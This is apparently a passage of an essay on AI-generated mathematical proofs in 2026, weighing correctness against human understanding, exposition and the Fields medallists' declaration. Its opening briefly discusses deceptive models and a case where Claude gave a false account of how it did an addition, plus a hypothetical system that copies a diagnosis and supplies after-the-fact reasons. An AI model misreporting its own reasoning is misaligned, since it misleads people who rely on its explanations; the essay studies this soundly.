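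A deceptive model would be a harder problem, and Kim and colleagues recommend examining its internals directly when the stakes are high. Researchers could also question a model while altering its internal state, then check whether its explanation fits the changes. Natural Language Autoencoders might help, although many details in their descriptions are false.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also objects that each explanation would depend on the path of one conversation, so other researchers would find it hard to repeat. Kim and colleagues propose having the model write a summary that people could share and criticise, but they haven't tested their proposal on learners.

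### Finding an answer and explaining why it is true

Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. This was a false report of how it found the sum, but a good explanation of why the answer is 95, and a child could learn addition from it.

A mathematician may need only this second kind of explanation. If an AI system found a theorem by trial and error and then supplied a clear proof, the proof would show why the theorem is true. A faithful record of the search could be much less useful. It might interest someone who wants to learn how to find such theorems, but it could also consist mostly of dead ends.

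Someone deciding whether to trust an unchecked answer needs to know how the system reached it. Suppose a doctor gives an AI system a patient's notes, which include a colleague's guess at the diagnosis. The system agrees with the colleague and lists textbook reasons. Its agreement is close to a second opinion if it reached the diagnosis from the symptoms, but adds no support if it copied the guess and added the reasons afterwards. The reasons could be identical in both cases, and each could be true of the disease without showing that this patient has it.

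A faithful report would show the doctor what to check next, but it wouldn't settle whether the diagnosis is right, since the system could have based its diagnosis on the symptoms and still been wrong. Without a faithful report, the doctor can remove the colleague's guess from the notes and ask again, which is the hint test in reverse. If the diagnosis changes, the doctor has learned something the original explanation left out.

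## What is a correct result worth before anyone understands it?

A doctor mainly wants the right diagnosis, and might accept one from a system with a good enough record even if nobody could follow its reasoning. Mathematicians often want more than a correct result, and many were unhappy with the AI proofs of 2026 even when they didn't doubt the results.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

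The geometer William Thurston gave the best-known defence of the view that understanding is the purpose of mathematics. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with how they advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the computer proof of the four colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that doubts about the result had little to do with it. He compared this to people new to computers, who may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that a list of answers wasn't what they wanted.

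Thurston pointed out that people can understand one piece of mathematics in many ways. They can think of the derivative of a function, for example, as the slope of a tangent line, the speed at an instant, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or the result of a rule that turns xⁿ into nxⁿ⁻¹. A student who knows only the rule can differentiate x³ but may not see why a ball thrown straight up has a speed of zero at the top.

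This helps explain why mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they already know. *Mathematical understanding* notes that doing so would make little sense if proofs only established truth. One example concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n by n grid in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. The VP ≠ VNP conjecture implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent is not bounded by any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026 and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations is at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c above zero, and OpenAI's gives exp(c(log n)^(5/4)). Both eventually exceed any fixed power nᵏ, which equals exp(k log n). Anthropic's result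 is stronger, so OpenAI's proof would have added nothing if only truth mattered, but people can compare the two to find out which ideas the theorem needs.

According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Thurston was responding to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example because he never published one of his major proofs in full. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that he had steered the discussion away from whether people can rely on the published record. Formal proofs largely meet that concern, but they can leave readers without the kind of ideas Thurston gave his colleagues. Levent Alpöge's code for the Riemann hypothesis, for example, gave mathematicians a complete proof but no readable account of its ideas.

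### The medallists' declaration

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, applied a similar view to AI. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), appeared on the blog of Terence Tao, one of the 25. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until, ideally, students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will rush out solutions faster than anyone can discuss and simplify them.

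A week earlier, Tao (2026) had given the example of the Navier–Stokes equations. A theorem about whether their solutions can blow up would not transform weather forecasting, because engineers already simulate fluids well and know the limits of their methods. Tao hoped that work on the problem would lay the groundwork for the next round of progress, and worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

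In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) objects to separating understanding from usefulness at all, because people need some understanding to know what to ask. For instance, an engineer might ask whether a process always settles down when the important question is how long it takes.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make a more philosophical argument. In *After Math* (2026), they asked whether AI might "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. In December they responded to Alpöge's result with *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should let people see for themselves why a theorem is true instead of taking someone's word for it, and that it must be intelligible and shareable to do this. Despite the title, their argument is about what proofs are for, not whether the Riemann hypothesis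 has one. Many people regard formal proofs as the ideal, and De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

Whether Alpöge's code is a proof depends partly on how one defines the word. One person might reserve it for arguments that people can share, and another might also use it for checked code, but both can agree that the theorem is true and that nobody can yet teach the argument to a class.

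### What people can do with a bare truth

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Number theorists had proved many results that depended on the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation. For example, Gary Miller devised a way to test whether a number is prime in the 1970s, and Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, any odd number n that isn't prime fails a quick arithmetic test for some base no greater than 2(ln n)². Alpöge's proof removes that condition, whether or not anyone understands the proof, so a 300-digit number that passes for all of the roughly 954,000 bases up to that limit must be prime. The practical gain is small because people already had other ways to prove that a number is prime.

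The gain for theory may also be smaller than the problem's fame suggests. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that AI had already shown that the relevant zeros lie within 3/8 of the line predicted by the hypothesis. He says this weaker result has most of the hypothesis's implications for number theory. If so, much of what people can still gain from the full proof is in its ideas.

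The philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson go further, arguing in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) that being correct is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if someone could turn it into a formal one, and they say it has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians need proofs to do.

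Correctness alone might not be enough. Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while searching for proofs, and with the oracle they would stop searching. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since the oracle gives only a verdict, while a formal proof contains an argument that people can try to extract.

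A result might not need to be correct to be valuable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem, and Percy Heawood found the error in it 11 years later. Heawood still used Kempe's method of swapping two colours along a chain of neighbouring regions to prove that five colours are enough for any map, and Appel and Haken relied on it in their proof of the original theorem.

Kempe's paper gave people a useful idea but no good reason to believe the theorem, whereas Alpöge's code gives excellent reason to believe its theorem but, so far, few ideas that other people can use. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that generating correct proofs "is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics". That seems too strong, because such a proof removed the "if" from Bach's theorem. But they are right that a correct proof can lack most of what people want from a proof.

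### Three replies

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that standards of understanding have always changed, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation to computer-assisted proofs. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't studied.

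These are good reasons not to require that one person understand everything. But when mathematicians divide a long proof among themselves, at least one person understands each part and can answer questions about it. When Alpöge released his proof, nobody could do that for large parts of it. Nguyen also notes that people happily use satellite navigation without expertise in measuring longitude. That example is weaker, because the engineers who build the satellites do understand how the system works.

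Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want to solve problems and see understanding as a means of doing so, to those who want understanding and see problems as a way to get it. Gowers thinks both attitudes are legitimate and doesn't want to tell problem-solvers that theirs is wrong.

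He also describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He began with cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

- 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- 7, 19, 37, 61
- 12, 18, 24
- 6, 6

Gowers found that the nth powers always lead to a row in which every number is n!, which for cubes is 3! = 6. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand the topic much better when he met it later in his education. He tells the story to support the medallists' claim that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. The story also suggests that some people can still learn from working on a problem that has already been solved. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that, so he still learned from working on it. Professional mathematicians would know about the proof and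 would get little credit for solving the problem again.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the results OpenAI released in October, 372 by his count. He knows of no direct practical use for them, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of new things with them. He thinks people can get the ideas out of AI proofs, though he thinks it will probably take years for the Riemann hypothesis.

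Aaronson adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas too. If they were, the practical case for human understanding would be much weaker, and the main reason left to pursue it would be that people value it for its own sake. He also wonders how many more such results will arrive while people are working on this one. If mathematicians could explain 50 major results a year and AI produced 400, the backlog would grow by 350 a year. Mathematicians might still explain any particular proof eventually, but many would remain unexplained.

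### How quickly people explained the AI proofs

Several AI results from 2026 became more readable within days or weeks. In October, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

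In other cases, people did this work before they published. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams released a paper with a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The paper also gives a faster way to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

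The 3SUM method lowers the number of steps from about n² to about n^1.9992. For a million numbers, this saves roughly 1%, before allowing for the extra work that a more complicated method probably needs, so nobody will use it for its speed. But researchers had based many other results on the assumption that no such improvement was possible, and those results lost their support whether or not anyone could explain the method. The explanation lets people look for larger savings.

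Aaronson's November post describes a similar division of labour for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that AI had generated the main ideas of their new method and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

Mathematicians took longer to start explaining a result when the first version was badly written. On 23 August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that overlapping maps can cover it, with coordinates that are complex numbers and fit together smoothly. Mathematicians had wondered since 1947 whether it has one. Alpöge wrote the paper with Claude, and it is nearly 100 pages long, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*, a column in *Quanta Magazine*. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called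 it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge accepted the criticism. Within about three weeks, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago had written a note that streamlined and clarified the argument, and Boris Alexeev at OpenAI had formally proved a version of the result. Abouzaid cautioned that mathematicians had only just begun to digest Alpöge's proof.

A counterexample can be easy to check and still explain very little. The Jacobian conjecture concerned functions, built from additions and multiplications, that turn one list of n complex numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches space near each point. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another function of the same kind undoes the original. One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding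 two different inputs that give the same output.

*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) credits Alpöge with an AI-assisted counterexample to a conjecture on 20 July, and reports that by mid-August mathematicians had moved on to asking what they could learn from it about the conjecture. They could be certain that the conjecture was false and still not know why it fails, or which similar statements are true. In The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers distinguishes a counterexample, which requires only one object that breaks a rule, from a proof, which has to cover every case. According to the article, he also thinks AI can prove difficult statements.

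Readers had much more trouble with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find approximate answers even slightly better than those standard methods give. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It used previous results without explaining why they applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant. When she asked the model Astra for two claims she needed to follow a central construction, it put them together from statements scattered throughout the paper. She called the construction "alien craziness" and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

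The model was useful here for reading the confusing paper, even though OpenAI's AI had produced it. Moshkovitz could also check Astra's account against the proof, so she didn't have to take it on trust.

These cases are too few and too recent to support a general estimate of how long exposition takes. They are also unusually prominent, and hundreds of less famous results may never attract someone like Engel or Moshkovitz. Still, the quick successes suggest that experts can do a lot quickly when an argument is fairly short or close to what they already know. It also helps to have someone to ask. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Collas complained that an earlier OpenAI paper named no author a puzzled reader could write to.

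### Three proofs at different stages

On 20 November Tao listed three new results according to how "digested" they were. Alpöge had worked on all three with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, put them in this order:

1. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up when no outside force acts on the fluid. They wrote a human-readable proof and a formal one.
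2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. People could technically read the paper and see the general strategy, but it still needed proper professional writing.
3. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. Tao expected that digesting it would take time, but noted that at least people could talk to its human author.

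The second proof follows a general strategy that experts had expected to work. A computer first calculates an approximate solution that keeps repeating its shape at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. A reader can understand this plan without being able to carry out the estimates, so people can partly understand a result.

The first proof was more readable partly because people had started earlier. In August, Alpöge and Buckmaster found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. According to Tao (2026), they spent several weeks reworking the arguments, which had significant AI input, into an acceptable form, and then had to release them on 8 September, far earlier than planned. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao by phone.

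Tao could then describe the strategy in a paragraph. It repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow, and the larger movements amplify each set until it dominates the flow. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that the work built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so specialists already knew much of the background. Thurston wrote that within a specialty, one person can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, while the same proof takes an hour as a talk and hours or days to read as a paper. In November, nobody, not even Alpöge, could explain all of the Riemann proof that quickly.

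In his note on the proof, Alpöge writes that he intends to understand the argument, speak about it and "write it properly". He also predicted that people would simplify it massively, "likely immediately". Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues posted their two much shorter editions, but these were still Lean code. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

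### What exposition involves

Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how people understand computer programs, suggests that understanding a proof may be like understanding a program. Suppose a program starts two counters at zero. For each number in a list, it adds the number to the first counter and 1 to the second, then it divides the first total by the second. A programmer who recognises this calculation can replace all the steps with the word "average".

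Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, calls such a familiar pattern a motif. His thesis program looked for motifs from a library and replaced each one with its name. This is roughly the reverse of running a program, in which a computer replaces each name with the steps it stands for. Sometimes a reader has to rearrange the steps before the motif appears. For instance, if the program being read also finds the largest number in the list as it goes, the reader has to separate the two jobs first.

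People can also discover motifs by noticing repetition. If the same 50 lines appear 1,000 times in a proof, they take up 50,000 lines, while stating them once as a lemma and citing it 1,000 times might take about 1,050. Letovsky therefore suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its length, excluding definitions and theorems already in the readers' shared library. An AI system can make a proof much longer than necessary by failing to introduce such definitions.

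Length is a useful but limited measure. The longer of Sernau and colleagues' two editions of the Riemann proof is easier to read, and a very short proof might depend on new definitions that nobody has learned to use. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria, and that being comprehensible may not be the same as being insightful.

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that mathematicians give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit they have given to new proofs. A step in mathematics is motivated if the reader can see its purpose. In the average example, a motivated explanation would include why someone wanted an average, which no amount of compression would reveal.

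Choosing good definitions may be the hardest part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says that one of his best theorems was surprisingly easy to prove once he had found the right framework, and that two of his definitions mattered more than the theorem. Other mathematicians later used his language in a 700-page book. In August, Collas wrote that no AI system could yet choose which definitions are worth making, though he saw no reason why one never would. The Unique Games proof soon provided a partial counterexample because it includes a new kind of code, a way of representing information. We don't yet know whether other mathematicians will find that code worth using.

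### Paying people to explain

Mathematicians haven't always respected this work. Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy's remark that exposition is "work for second-rate minds". M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what these institutions chose to reward.

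Tao has called for a change in these rewards. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports on a lecture in which he said AI is good at producing and checking proofs, but difficulties arise when people have to evaluate and explain them. McBurnett quotes him as wanting less emphasis on being first and more on exposition, refereeing and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

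Collas adds that this work takes more effort than checking and can take years. AI companies can announce a theorem and leave university researchers to make it usable, often without paying them. AI could reduce that effort, as it did for Moshkovitz, but it would still be unclear who should do the rest.

Tao has also tried using AI for this purpose. In October, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to take arguments that rule out Siegel zeros and explore them by applying them to the "tenth discriminant". A Siegel zero is a hypothetical zero that would violate the generalised Riemann hypothesis in an especially troublesome way. Gauss had found nine negative whole numbers with a special property related to factorisation, and mathematicians proved in the twentieth century that there is no tenth. Since people already know the answer, the exercise can only add to their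 understanding of the method.

### When a result works without a theory

*AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) compares mathematicians to someone who is both astronomer and telescope, because they have always produced results with their own minds. AI separates the two roles, as instruments did in the sciences long ago. Scientists are used to instruments that show them things they can't explain, and in many sciences an unexplained result can be useful straight away.

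Millions of people have taken metformin for diabetes over more than 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Carter uses the drug in *The Legibility Problem* to introduce a concern about AI. Metformin came from a long series of human steps, from herbal medicine to chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. AI systems might instead produce discoveries in concepts that people don't have, and in such numbers that nobody could sort through them. Carter worries that useful discoveries would then be "effectively stranded".

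Metformin shows that people can use a discovery without a full theory of it. Doctors need to know what the substance is, what dose to give, whom it helps and what harm it can do, and they can learn this from trials. An AI-designed drug could pass the same trials. Carter writes that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret, and that would be true of a result written in a form that nobody could turn into a recipe or an experiment, however good the result was.

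Even so, a theory of how a drug works would be useful. A trial shows how the drug affects people like those who took part. Someone who knows how it works can better predict its effect on a patient with an unusual illness, or design a related drug with fewer side effects. As with the 3SUM method, people can use the result without an explanation, but need one to improve it deliberately.

Carter proposes a "translation layer" of AI systems that explain discoveries instead of making them, along with public stores of AI findings that people could search and question. Given the experiments on teaching people with AI, it would be important to test whether scientists can apply these explanations to new problems.

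The science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined a more extreme version in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a story published in *Nature* in 2000 and written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. "Metahumans", people with greatly enhanced intelligence, have moved far ahead of ordinary humans and share their findings in a way that excludes them. The journal has received no original research for 25 years. Human scientists now interpret the metahumans' work by studying translations of their papers or taking apart their devices. The editor admits that people could question the value of doing this but defends it, partly because humans may find uses that the metahumans overlooked.

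The interpreters in Chiang's story learn from discoveries that aren't theirs, just as Engel learned from a construction that an AI system had helped to find. But the metahumans have little interest in explaining themselves, whereas Moshkovitz could ask Astra questions and get useful answers. Mathematicians therefore have a better chance of understanding than Chiang's scientists had, if they have time to ask and can check the answers.
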